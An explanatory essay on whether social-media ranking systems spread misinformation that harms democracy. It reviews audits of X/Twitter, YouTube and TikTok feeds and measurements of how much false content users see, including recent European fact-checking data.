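Someone who believes that officials rigged the count has little reason to obey the winners or wait for the next election. The losing side may be a minority of voters, but it is usually a large one, and the winners cannot easily govern if most of that side thinks they have no right to.

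After the 2020 US presidential election, Donald Trump claimed that Joe Biden had won because of fraud. Courts rejected dozens of lawsuits, and a hand recount in Georgia confirmed that Biden had won the state. Yet in 2023 nearly 70% of Republicans questioned the election's legitimacy, according to polls that Stephan Lewandowsky and John Cook cite in the University of Bristol's *Disinformation campaigns are undermining democracy. Here's how we can fight back*.

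The belief that Biden won only through fraud has also been stable. In Monmouth University's polls, about three in ten Americans said they held it in both November 2020 and June 2023. Twitter and Facebook had suspended Trump's accounts for most of that time, so the belief evidently did not need his own posts to persist, though we can learn little from the suspensions about how it formed. Probably only some of these respondents were expressing partisan loyalty rather than what they believed.

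On 6 January 2021, as Congress met to certify the result, Trump told a rally near the White House that opponents had stolen the election and urged the crowd to go to the Capitol. Roughly 2,000 people forced their way in and stopped the proceedings for several hours. Many of the people prosecutors later charged had said they came because they thought the election was fraudulent.

For most of the attackers, then, the belief was part of the reason for being there, but it was far from sufficient. Three in ten American adults, more than 75 million people, held it, and fewer than one in 30,000 of them entered the building. The losing candidate's summons to a particular place on a particular day also seems to have mattered a great deal.

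The January 6 attack on the Capitol delayed the decision but did not defeat it. Congress finished counting the electoral votes early the next morning, although 147 of its members voted to reject the results of at least one state. The outcome depended less on how many citizens believed the claim that the election was stolen than on a few hundred judges, state officials and legislators, most of whom did not act on it.

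### "Epistemic integrity" and fractured realities

Most people cannot check facts about vaccines or elections for themselves. A parent cannot run a vaccine trial, and a voter cannot recount a state's ballots, so both have to trust strangers whose job is to check. Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, in *Misinformation and the epistemic integrity of democracy*, argue that democracy relies on a body of shared knowledge, including trust in elections and reliable evidence about policy, and that organised disinformation campaigns are undermining it. ("Epistemic" means concerned with knowledge.)

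In their shorter account, Lewandowsky and Cook explain that such campaigns work by attacking the people who produce the evidence as well as the evidence itself. They write that the fossil fuel industry understood the consequences of its products by the 1960s but spent decades funding organisations that denied climate change. Climate scientists received hate mail, Trump's allies falsely accused election workers of fraud, and politicians now attack researchers who study misinformation. Some operatives worked on campaigns about both climate change and COVID-19, and Lewandowsky and Cook think a suspicion of government solutions connects the two.

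On this account, a campaign can succeed without persuading a majority. A carbon tax needs broad support for many years, so lasting doubt in a large minority may be enough to stall it. Lewandowsky and Cook also say that the climate campaign delayed action by several decades, but that is harder to establish because voters and companies had other reasons to resist higher energy prices. Much of the campaign also took place before social media existed, so it is better evidence about organised lying than about ranking systems.

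*Fractured Reality* (Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2026), a report from the European Commission's research service, gives platforms a larger role. It argues that engagement ranking favours content that threatens democracy, because people pay most attention to what is negative, emotional and full of conflict. Platforms also help like-minded people gather and confirm one another's views. According to the report, the result is an unprecedented splintering of perceived realities, and democracy cannot survive without some shared reality.

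They also think the aim of manipulation has changed. Lies used to be meant to be believed, but much of today's material mixes truth with falsehood to distract people and make them distrustful. They call the loose network that produces it the "fantasy-industrial complex". The Joint Research Centre's *Fractured reality* (2026), the Commission's announcement of the study, includes politicians, media outlets, influencers and ordinary citizens in this network. *The implications of epistemic polarization and factual relativism* likewise treats distrust of experts and democratic institutions as a broader threat than any single false claim.

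If this theory is right, experiments that test whether people believe a particular false story could miss most of the damage. The theory is also harder to refute, because its defenders can explain away a finding that false posts changed nobody's beliefs. But it does predict that heavier exposure to such content lowers trust in courts, scientists or election officials, even among people who reject the individual claims. A fall in trust counts as damage only if it happens for bad reasons, since some institutions deserve less trust than they get.

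### Leaders, distrust and dissent

Ranking systems may not be the main source of either belief. Lewandowsky and Cook call Republican doubts about the 2020 election a direct result of disinformation from Trump, who had the attention of news organisations across the country. Television spread the claims too, and in 2023 Fox News paid $787.5 million to settle a lawsuit by Dominion, a maker of voting machines, over broadcasts that falsely linked its machines to fraud. Evidence discussed later suggests that television also affected how people behaved during the pandemic.

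A comparison with 2024 supports the same conclusion. The Pew Research Center found that more than eight in ten supporters of Kamala Harris, who lost and conceded, thought that officials had run that election well. Only about one in five Trump voters had thought so in 2020. Both losing sides had access to social media, and the most obvious difference was the losing candidate's behaviour. Two elections cannot prove that this behaviour explains the gap, and a ranking system might still have spread Trump's claims further than a chronological feed would have.

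Distrust may also come before false belief. *Fractured Reality* lists inequality, economic insecurity, partisan identity and growing distrust of institutions among the conditions that lead people to look for alternative sources, and some of those people then refuse vaccines. A parent who already distrusts the CDC might find another reason to refuse if one false claim disappeared. Distrust and false belief could also reinforce each other, and the report describes such a feedback loop. The timing of the fall in vaccination can't show what caused it, because in the same years the pandemic closed clinics and schools and brought bitter arguments about COVID-19 rules.

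Near a threshold, though, even a minor cause can matter. If false content accounted for only a tenth of the fall in MMR coverage since 2019–20, that would still mean about 10,000 fewer kindergartners covered each year. This is one reason estimates of Facebook's effect on vaccination matter, even if they turn out to be small.

The hardest objection to answer is that dissent on health policy is part of self-government. Voters may decide that parents should have the final say over vaccines, and accept that more people will get measles. That choice can be unwise even if the voters hold no false beliefs. Many European countries do not recommend routine COVID-19 vaccination for healthy children, so an American who wants the same policy is not necessarily misinformed. The March ruling against Kennedy's appointments was based on the legal procedure for making them, and a government that followed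 the procedure could make many of the same changes.

Uscinski (2024) complains that some researchers conflate objectively false information with views they merely find objectionable. Lewandowsky and Cook are open to this criticism when they list doubts about the effectiveness of lockdowns beside the claim that 5G phone masts caused COVID-19. The claim about phone masts is plainly false, but competent researchers disagreed about how well lockdowns worked, and whether the benefits outweighed the harms also depends on values.

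A better test is whether people would keep their opinion if they accepted the relevant facts. A parent who opposes school vaccine requirements because they believe the MMR vaccine causes autism might change sides on learning that it does not, while a parent who puts family choice first would not. In 2025, Texas made school vaccine exemptions easier to get, though the state had more than half of the measles cases reported so far that year, according to Dayton Daily News' *National childhood vaccination rates fall again as exemptions set another record*. Either kind of parent could have supported the law, and we can't tell from the legislature's vote how many there were of each.

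## Audits of what ranking systems promote

Audits test whether a ranking system gives false content extra exposure, which is the first link in the chain. Many of the best-known audits examine Twitter, now X, partly because outsiders could collect its posts and view counts and the company has published much of its ranking code.

### How X scores a post

X published the code behind its ranked "For You" feed in March 2023 and a newer version in January 2026. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, trace a post through the 2023 system. When a user opened the feed, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts. Roughly half came from accounts the user followed. It found the rest by grouping users into communities and following the connections between accounts. A simple statistical model then discarded the weaker candidates. Finally, a neural network took in several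 thousand facts about the user, the author and the post, and estimated the probability that the user would like, repost, reply to or otherwise react to the post.

The system combined these probabilities into one score:

S = Σ w·p

p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, w is the weight X gave that reaction, and Σ means adding up the products for all kinds of reaction. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. Posts with higher scores appeared higher in the feed.

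Suppose the system has to order two posts for the same user. Post A is a photo of a rescued dog, and post B says that a common vaccine is dangerous. The probabilities here are invented:

| | Like | Repost | Reply | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.2175 | 0.175 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.2375 | 0.110 |

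With the 2023 weights, post A scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 1.0 × 0.05 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.2175. The user is four times as likely to like post A as post B, but post B ranks first because the user is three times as likely to reply to it. In August 2026, X published new weights, with a weight of 5.0 for a reply. If the weights for likes and reposts stay the same, post A would rank above post B.

The formula has no term for truth. A predicted reply from a doctor raises post B's score by the same amount whether the reply would correct the post or offer thanks. The 2023 system also predicted negative feedback, but people can dislike a true post and enjoy a false one. False posts therefore gain from this kind of ranking only if they provoke more of the rewarded reactions than true posts do. In Europe, accounts that often publish false content do seem to attract more interactions for their size, as the next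 section describes, but interactions are not the same as views. The code alone can't show whether false posts gain, because outsiders could not rebuild the neural network from what the company released, as Corsi (2024) points out in *Evaluating Twitter’s algorithmic amplification of low-credibility content*.

### Twitter's own experiment

Huszár and colleagues at Twitter could compare real users directly because the company had kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed, a group with nearly two million accounts active each day. Between April and mid-August 2020, they measured how far tweets from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries spread in this group and in a sample of users with ranked feeds.

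Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties, in some cases to more than three times the level in a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries, it increased the reach of the main right-wing party more than that of the main left-wing one. In Germany, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The increase was 167% for Canada's Conservatives and 43% for its Liberals, and 176% for Britain's Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

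A legislator's party, however, did not predict how much ranking increased their reach. Both findings can be true because a party's reach counts each user once. If ranking brings two politicians 100 extra viewers each, their party gains 200 viewers when the viewers are all different people, but only 100 when they are the same people. So one party can gain more than another simply because its members' new audiences overlap less.

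These results don't measure false content, but others bear on it indirectly. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in the same country. By one set of ratings, ranking favoured partisan American news outlets over centrist ones. But it gave Breitbart, which Corsi later counted as low-credibility, a smaller boost than it gave right-wing outlets as a group.

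When Twitter announced the findings in 2021, it cautioned that they showed what the system amplified, and that explaining why would be much harder because the outcome depended on users as well as software. The percentages describe the system as it was in mid-2020. The ranking changed over the years, and Twitter had used the same experiment to improve it.

### Views compared at equal engagement

In January 2023 Twitter began giving researchers view counts for each tweet. This let Corsi measure the reach of low-credibility sources without the company's help. Corsi collected about 2.7 million English-language tweets about COVID-19 and climate change from a two-week period and kept those that linked to a website with a reliability rating. About 88,000 linked to low-credibility sites and 188,000 to high-credibility ones.

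Popular accounts get more views whatever they post, so Corsi divided the tweets into 16 groups by the author's followers and the tweet's engagement. Within these groups, low-credibility tweets about COVID-19 averaged 19.2% more views than other tweets, and those about climate change averaged 95.8% more. Most of the difference came from tweets with the most engagement by authors with the most followers. The advantage was larger for abusive tweets and larger still, by about 140 to 155 percentage points, for authors with the verification badge that Twitter used to give to prominent people.

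This is unusually direct evidence that Twitter favoured unreliable sources, but it depends on an odd comparison. If two tweets each drew 100 reactions, one from 10,000 views and the other from 20,000, Corsi's method counts the second as amplified. Yet its readers reacted half as often, which an engagement ranking system would normally count against it. The extra views may have come from the ranking system or from followers who read without reacting, including people using the chronological feed. Corsi acknowledges that followers, engagement and views all affect one another. The groups were also broad, so two authors in the top group could have had very different audiences.

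A newspaper's poor rating also does not establish that a particular story is false. For example, the most-viewed low-credibility tweet in the top group linked to a *Daily Mail* article about a British Army unit that allegedly monitored critics of lockdown.

### Automated accounts

Researchers can control a user's history completely by creating automated accounts. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, set up 20 such accounts before the 2022 US midterm elections. Each began by following one candidate in a close Senate race. Twice a day it followed six more accounts, either from Twitter's suggestions or from people its existing contacts had retweeted. Twitter restricted two of the automated accounts, which left 18.

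From 2 to 25 November, each account logged in twice a day and recorded the first 50 tweets in both its ranked and chronological feeds. The researchers then looked for tweets about 135 false, misleading or unconfirmed election rumours, such as the claim that using a Sharpie pen invalidates a ballot. They also looked for links to websites on a list of unreliable sources.

| Accounts followed | Feed | Sessions with an election rumour | Low-quality links, share of all tweets | Low-quality links, share of all links |
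|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly left-leaning (5 accounts) | Chronological | 2.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| | Ranked | 0.4% | 0.1% | 9.0% |
| Mixed (8 accounts) | Chronological | 2.6% | 2.5% | 11.0% |
| | Ranked | 6.0% | 1.3% | 20.0% |
| Mostly right-leaning (5 accounts) | Chronological | 14.2% | 5.8% | 31.5% |
| | Ranked | 28.3% | 0.7% | 29.3% |

Ranking doubled the share of sessions with a rumour for the right-leaning accounts. The changes for the other accounts could be due to chance. The ranked feed showed every group fewer links to unreliable websites, because it showed fewer links of any kind. Links appeared in about 19% of the tweets in the right-leaning accounts' chronological feeds and about 2% of those in their ranked feeds. But the share of links that led to unreliable websites roughly doubled for the left-leaning and mixed accounts.

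The share of all tweets matters more for a reader's exposure, and by that measure ranking reduced contact with unreliable websites. But a list of websites misses falsehoods that people spread without links. The rumour count includes these posts, and ranking increased that count for right-leaning accounts. However, it covers any tweet on the subject of a rumour, perhaps including some that debunk it.

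The choice of whom to follow mattered more than the ranking. On the chronological feed alone, right-leaning accounts saw rumours in more than five times as many sessions as left-leaning ones. Platforms also influence whom users follow by suggesting accounts. But an earlier audit by the same group compared accounts that followed Twitter's suggestions with accounts that followed people their friends had retweeted, and the contacts of those that followed the suggestions were less likely to share false election stories.

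The 18 accounts never liked, shared or replied to anything. Duskin and colleagues chose this partly to avoid spreading false claims during an election. This isolates the effect of whom the accounts followed, but the audit could not detect a loop in which a user reacts to rumours and is then shown more of them.

The audit by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara mentioned earlier used the same method on X before the 2024 presidential election, comparing partisan test accounts with balanced ones. The 120 accounts followed either only news outlets and political figures or nobody. X recommended more posts from an account's own political side and fewer from the other, and accounts that followed nobody got right-leaning feeds. The audit measured the political leaning of posts but not their accuracy.

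The fear about YouTube was that its recommendations lead people step by step to extremist videos. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2024) studied the recommendations with bots that first watched the videos a real person had watched. Some bots then continued with that person's actual choices, while others picked from the recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people had, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting that history after about 30 videos.

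These results suggest that, at least since YouTube changed its system in 2019, much of users' partisan viewing has come from their own choices. They do not show that the videos YouTube recommends are accurate, because a politically moderate channel can still make false claims about health.

TikTok mostly recommends videos from accounts users don't follow, so auditors have no natural chronological feed to compare with. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues instead compared automated accounts trained on Republican videos with accounts trained on Democratic ones. Across 323 experiments in three states, the accounts watched about 394,000 videos. Republican-trained accounts received about 11.8% more videos from their own side than Democratic-trained accounts did. TikTok therefore treated the two groups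 differently, but the experiments could not show whether it amplified either party relative to an unranked feed. The researchers also classified the videos by partisanship rather than truth.

### The feeds of real people

Automated accounts don't have opinions, so some researchers copy volunteers' feeds and ask the volunteers about the posts. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed, hiding the page while it worked, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order.

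The ranked tweets were more emotional, more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than the chronological ones. Participants said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about those opponents. They did not prefer the political tweets the system picked for them, which suggests that it selected tweets more for provoking them than for being what they wanted. When the researchers rebuilt the feed from tweets participants said they valued, it contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the reader.

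The survey had no question about whether the tweets were true. Hostile posts may be false more often than friendly ones, but some are accurate, such as those about a real scandal, and some friendly posts are false, such as those promoting garlic as a defense against COVID-19.

News coverage of a new study of X in August 2026 showed the same gap between what researchers measured and what people conclude. Bonk (2026) reported on the study for the technology site Engadget under the headline *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats*. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study itself, measured values rather than rage or falsehood.

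Epstein and colleagues recorded the X feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and asked them how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others. A language model labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers then correlated each person's ranking of the values with the ranking implied by their feed (−1 would mean the reverse order). Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the values that X's ranking favoured when it chose among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the user's own. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a second study found a slight match for Republicans (0.04).

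They suggest that replies explain the difference. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. X gave replies a heavy weight, so a Democrat who argues with conservative posts may get more of them. That would fit the scoring formula, but the direct evidence is limited to 961 reactions by 149 people. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, reports that Epstein called the study observational and did not want to speculate about the cause of the party difference. Conservative posts may just be more common on X, and a 2023 experiment there, covered in a later section, also found more of them in ranked feeds.

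The findings may already be out of date. IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the platform had since cut recommendations of such posts about tenfold. X had not formally responded. The lower reply weight dates from the same month and would reduce such recommendations, as the example of the two posts shows, but that does not establish how large the reduction was.

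### Rebuilding the system in a simulation

Outside auditors cannot change X's code and observe the effect, so Li and Gao tried to do the equivalent by training a small version of the 2023 system on tweets about the 2024 US election. They used ratings of linked websites to identify low-credibility tweets, drew 2,500 of these and 2,500 high-credibility ones, and simulated how far each would spread under different scoring rules.

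The paper's title needs correcting, because low-credibility tweets on the real platform received on average only about a third as many views as high-credibility ones. They did have an advantage in the kind of reaction they drew. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the replies, reposts and quotes for low-credibility tweets and 46% for high-credibility tweets, while low-credibility tweets drew more reposts.

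X's heavy weight on replies worked slightly against unreliable sources. When Li and Gao halved it in the simulation, low-credibility tweets gained exposure relative to the others. About three quarters of the 2,083 other combinations of weights they tried also helped low-credibility tweets. The weights that X published in August 2026, which might reduce angry arguments, made no detectable difference to the relative exposure of low-credibility tweets.

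Li and Gao argue that the problem comes from adding up the reactions, because enough expected likes can make up for a lack of expected replies. They propose multiplying each score by a number between 0 and 1 that falls as expected replies and quotes fall below a threshold. In the simulation, this reduced low-credibility tweets' share of all exposure by 5% to 8% in relative terms, without lowering expected engagement.

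But when Li and Gao had a language model rate 400 of the tweets by their content, they found that the rule moved the misleading ones down slightly less than the rest. They found the same for 851 tweets that X users had annotated with fact-checking notes, nearly all of which called the tweet misleading. The rule penalised a pattern of reactions that is common among unreliable websites but that misleading tweets did not share.

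The simulated system scores each tweet from 18 facts about the author, the text and the time of day, and uses no information about the reader, whereas X makes a separate prediction for every user. The simulation can therefore show how a scoring rule treats different kinds of tweets on average, but not whether a particular person, such as a parent already worried about vaccines, would see more false posts.

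Simulations can also address a weakness of experiments on individuals, which leave the surrounding society unchanged. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. The model first estimates which posts each user sees, then which of them the user retweets. It described each month better than a copy of the previous month did, except in March 2020, when the pandemic took hold in Italy.

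In the model, moving everybody to a chronological feed made people retweet slightly less, but they spread their attention over more sources, and the audiences of different sources overlapped more. Prompting users to think about accuracy, or warning them about manipulation in advance, barely changed that overlap. If the result holds in reality, ranking helps to produce the separate publics that worried Habermas, and an experiment with a few thousand individual users could miss this effect. However, the model had no data on what anyone saw. It estimated this from past retweets and tended to make audiences look more separate than they were.

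### Why the results disagree

The audits give different answers partly because they ask different questions, and only some of them ask about unreliable or false content at all.

| Audit | Period | Compared with | How it identified false content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | 2020 | Random users on a chronological feed | Did not measure it |
| Duskin and colleagues | November 2022 | The same account's chronological feed | Ratings of linked websites; tweets about known rumours |
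| Corsi | January 2023 | High-credibility tweets with similar engagement and followers | Ratings of linked websites |
| Milli and colleagues | February 2023 | The same user's chronological feed | Did not measure it |
| Epstein and colleagues | Autumn 2024 | Posts from followed accounts | Did not measure it |
| Li and Gao | 2024 tweets, simulated | Other scoring rules | Ratings of linked websites; a small set of tweets rated one by one |

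Two sensible baselines can give different amplification figures for the same feed. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* compares the share of a group's tweets that appeared on a user's screen with the share for everyone the user follows. Suppose the accounts a woman follows publish 1,000 tweets in a day and 100 of them, or 10%, reach her screen. If unreliable accounts wrote 50 of the tweets and 10 of those reached her, their rate is 20%, twice the overall rate, so their amplification is 100%. But if those accounts post mostly at breakfast, when she logs in, a chronological feed might have shown her the same 10 tweets, in which case their amplification relative to that feed would be zero.

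The date of an audit matters because companies keep changing their ranking systems. Duskin and colleagues describe an earlier audit by Bandy and Diakopoulos, in which junk news sites received a larger share of exposure on Twitter's ranked feed than on its chronological one. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), which recorded real users' feeds over three weeks, found that ranking showed people less news but from slightly more trustworthy sources. Both findings may be right, since the two studies covered different years. The studies also used different kinds of accounts, and the accounts in Duskin's study show how much a result can depend on whom an account follows.

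Website ratings probably cause the most confusion. A ranking system that hides links will look better on this measure even if it promotes the same false claims in plain text, screenshots or videos. Duskin and colleagues warn that research based on such ratings could encourage platforms to suppress links and neglect other signs of poor quality. Li and Gao's checks of individual tweets point to the same weakness, because a rule that demoted unreliable sources did not demote misleading tweets.

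In the evidence so far, ranking on Twitter and X fairly consistently promoted hostile and partisan posts, but its effect on false content varied with the measure and the user. The best evidence that it spread falsehoods is that rumours doubled for right-leaning accounts, a result based on five accounts over about three weeks.

Even a much larger audit that checked every post for accuracy would not show whether anyone believed the posts. An audit also cannot show what a platform would be like without ranking, because people write their posts with the current system in mind.

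Amplification is a relative measure, so researchers cannot tell from it alone how much false content people see. For that, they need to know what large numbers of ordinary users see.

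## How much false content people see

Estimates of the share of content people see that is false range from 0.1% to 25%, and careful researchers produced both figures. Each estimate is the amount of false content divided by the amount of content in some larger body, and researchers have made very different choices about what to count in both amounts.

### Ways of counting

In much of the early work, volunteers installed browser-tracking software that logged the pages they visited, and researchers counted the visits to low-credibility sites. Budak and colleagues, who reviewed many of these studies in 2024, describe one list of 490 such sites, drawn from fact-checkers' lists and the debunking site Snopes. Another study used ratings of 3,592 sites by the company NewsGuard. Tracking software does not depend on people's memories, but it records little of what happens inside a platform, especially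 in phone apps, so it misses a false claim that someone reads in a Facebook post without clicking on anything.

The platforms' own logs are the best data on exposure because they record every post that appears on every screen. Companies release little of this data, mostly as totals that they select.

Outside researchers who can collect enough posts and view counts can also draw a sample and ask fact-checkers to judge each post. This catches false claims that lists of websites miss, but the result depends on how the researchers found the posts.

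Counting shares is easier than counting views but gives a distorted picture. In one American study of Facebook, fake news sites received 2.5% of all clicks on links, but 7.0% of clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times. A researcher with data on only the widely shared links would have overestimated fake news sites' share of clicks almost threefold.

### Low estimates from 2016 to 2021

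Most of the low estimates come from the United States and begin with the 2016 election:

| Period | What researchers counted | Out of what | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the 2016 election | Americans' visits to the 490 sites | Visits to news sites | 5.9% |
| 2016 campaign | Links to untrustworthy sources | Political links seen on Twitter | 6.7% |
| 2016–2018 | Fake news websites | Americans' whole media diet, including television | 0.1% |
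| 2016–2019 | Far-left and far-right channels | YouTube watch time | Under 0.5% |
| 2017–2021 | Untrustworthy websites | Web traffic in the US, UK, France and Germany | 0.1–4.4% |

Most of the difference between 5.9% and 0.1% comes from changing the denominator from news sites to all media, since people spend far more time watching television than reading news online. Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, which is far higher than any of these figures.

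Large absolute numbers help explain that belief. Facebook reported that posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts, had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. The press repeated this figure widely, but few reports added that the posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in the news feed, or one item in 25,000.

Both numbers can be true because a person counts as "reached" after a single post. Suppose someone sees 200 items a day on Facebook, or 73,000 a year. At one in 25,000, about three of them would be Russian. A later section covers whether those posts changed any votes.

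The percentage can also mislead, because a news feed includes wedding photos and adverts. Content that makes up 0.004% of the feed could be a much larger share of its political posts. Budak and colleagues accept that the absolute figures are huge, but expect such a tiny part of what people see to have small effects.

### Concentration and demand

Averages also don't show how unevenly exposure is spread. During and just after the 2016 campaign, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. At that concentration, if 10,000 users saw 10,000 such links, or one each on average, 100 users would have seen an average of 80. The other 9,900 would have seen 2,000 between them, so most would have seen none.

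Other studies also found that a minority of people accounted for most of the exposure. The fifth of Americans with the most conservative information diets made 62% of the visits to the 490 sites. Less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. On Twitter, 1% of users received 70% of the exposures to Russian influence accounts.

The concentration of exposure matters for the theories of democratic harm. In the jury example with voters slightly better than chance, a falsehood had to mislead nearly 6% of a large electorate to make the majority wrong, so misleading 1% of users would not be enough. But small groups can do other kinds of damage. Measles can spread when 3% to 6% of people are unvaccinated, and about 2,000 people stormed the Capitol. For this reason, Budak and colleagues want platforms to report exposure among the heaviest consumers as well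 as average exposure.

Sharing of false content is at least as concentrated as exposure to it. Iyer (2024), in *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment*, summarises a study by Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg of 664,391 registered American voters on Twitter. Between August and November 2020, about 0.3% of them, roughly 2,000 people, shared 80% of the fake news. These "supersharers", as the researchers call them, were more likely than the comparison groups to be female, older and Republican. At most 7.1% appeared to be bots, and the rest seem to have retweeted repeatedly by hand.

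About a fifth of the heaviest consumers of fake news in the study followed a supersharer. A chronological feed would not limit the reach of such accounts, because it favours frequent posters.

Budak and colleagues conclude that audience demand explains more of the exposure than algorithms do. Americans who watch extremist channels on YouTube are more likely to have expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment in earlier surveys, and many subscribe to the channels or reach them through links on fringe sites. In one study, 41% of views of far-right videos followed a link from outside YouTube. In another, only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to an extremist channel. When Parler, a far-right social network, went offline after the Capitol attack, its users' overall consumption of fringe content did not measurably fall, because they moved to similar sites.

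These studies are good evidence that many people look for extreme material, but weaker evidence about false content in general, since most of them counted extremist or partisan channels. A person who would never search for a far-right video might still watch one that makes a false claim about cancer when it appears in their feed. The effects of demand and ranking are also hard to separate, because recommendations influence which accounts people follow. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback limits what the studies can show.

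### The European measurements of 2025

The most extensive recent measurement comes from SIMODS, the project in which Science Feedback and its partners had fact-checkers judge widely viewed posts in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. It defines the share of false content as

share = F ÷ (F + C + U) × 100%

where F is the number of false or misleading posts, C the number of credible ones and U the number that nobody could verify, mostly opinions. The calculation leaves out entertainment and other irrelevant posts. It also leaves out "abusive" posts, such as hate speech, and "borderline" posts, which feed a misleading story without stating an outright falsehood. One borderline post insinuated that Jews and Ukrainians secretly controlled the Polish government.

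The results for October 2025 varied greatly between platforms:

| Platform | False or misleading | False, borderline or abusive | Share of the false posts with AI-generated images or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 43.2% | 24% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 33.6% | 7% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 27.0% | 19% |
| X | 10.6% | 31.8% | 4.4% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 16.2% | 2.6% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 4.1% | 0% |

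The second column also counts borderline and abusive posts in both the numerator and the denominator. The 95% confidence interval for TikTok's 25.0% is 22.6% to 27.5%.

Health accounted for 43% of the false posts, the war in Ukraine for 23% and national politics for 12%. On Instagram, about 80% of the false posts concerned health. The most common false message in the sample was that diet or folk remedies can treat major diseases, with claims such as "Lemon detoxifies the body". People who rely on these remedies instead of medicine mostly harm themselves, so much of this content matters less to collective decisions than its volume suggests. But the next two most common health messages were that conventional medicine is unnecessary or harmful and that vaccines are unsafe, which could lower vaccination and trust in health authorities.

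The team's search method probably raised the figures. The team searched for about 100 terms in each language. Half were neutral, such as "migrants", and the rest were ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". Fact-checkers dropped a term from the second half if its first 20 search results contained no viral misinformation, so half the list consisted of terms known to return false posts. Weighting the sample by views cannot fully correct this, because the weights apply only to posts that the searches returned.

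Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, tested how much the choice of terms mattered in the project's first wave, from spring 2025. They repeatedly drew new sets of terms at random from the list, leaving some out and counting others more than once, and recalculated the share each time. TikTok's estimate was 20.1%, and its interval widened from 17.9–22.6% to 12.6–25.5%. Disagreements between fact-checkers mattered much less. Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because new sets drawn from a list that leans towards misleading terms will usually lean the same way.

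Between the two waves, TikTok's share rose from about 20% to 25% and YouTube's from about 8.5% to 12%, while the other platforms changed little. Science Feedback treats the overall stability as a sign that the measure is sound. The two increases are harder to interpret because TikTok and YouTube were the platforms that gave the team a new source of data for the second wave. Differences in data collection could also explain part of the gap between LinkedIn and the other platforms, since LinkedIn supplied a random sample of posts and the team had to search for posts on the others.

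### False posts made with AI

The second wave was the first to count AI-generated images and video in false posts. TikTok and YouTube had by far the largest shares, partly because both are video platforms. More than half of these posts on each platform concerned health. The AI-generated false posts in the sample had about 34 million views, 69% of them on TikTok.

In one YouTube video, an invented doctor in a white coat, "Dr. Isabela Navarro", claimed that honey raises men's testosterone. The channel had 27,800 subscribers, earned money from YouTube and published only videos featuring her. The video had 61,700 views and no label identifying it as AI-generated.

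Only 16.5% of the AI-generated false posts carried a visible label, and most of those were on TikTok. Science Feedback also gives labelling rates for individual platforms, the highest of which is 14%, on TikTok. These cannot be right, because the overall rate cannot be higher than the highest platform's rate. They add up to almost exactly 16.5%, so each is probably the number of labelled posts on that platform as a percentage of the AI-generated false posts on all platforms.

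Fact-checkers identified AI content by eye and did not try to identify AI-written text, so the true shares of AI content are probably higher. The figures do not show whether AI has increased the total amount of false content people see, since without AI people might have filmed videos making the same claims.

### Why both sets of figures can be right

One person's day can produce very different exposure percentages, depending on what is measured. Suppose a woman visits 20 news pages, one of them on an unreliable site, and watches 200 TikTok videos. Eight of the videos are about health or politics, and two of those are false. The unreliable site accounts for 5% of her news visits, while the false videos are 25% of the health and politics videos she watches and 1% of all her videos. If she spends one of her 400 minutes of media use that day on the unreliable page, it accounts for 0.25% of her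 media time.

The SIMODS figure, like the 25% in this example, is the share of posts on the chosen topics that are false. If posts on those topics make up 4% of what people watch on TikTok, false ones make up about 1% of the whole feed. If they make up 20%, the false share is about 5%. SIMODS did not measure how much of a feed these topics occupy.

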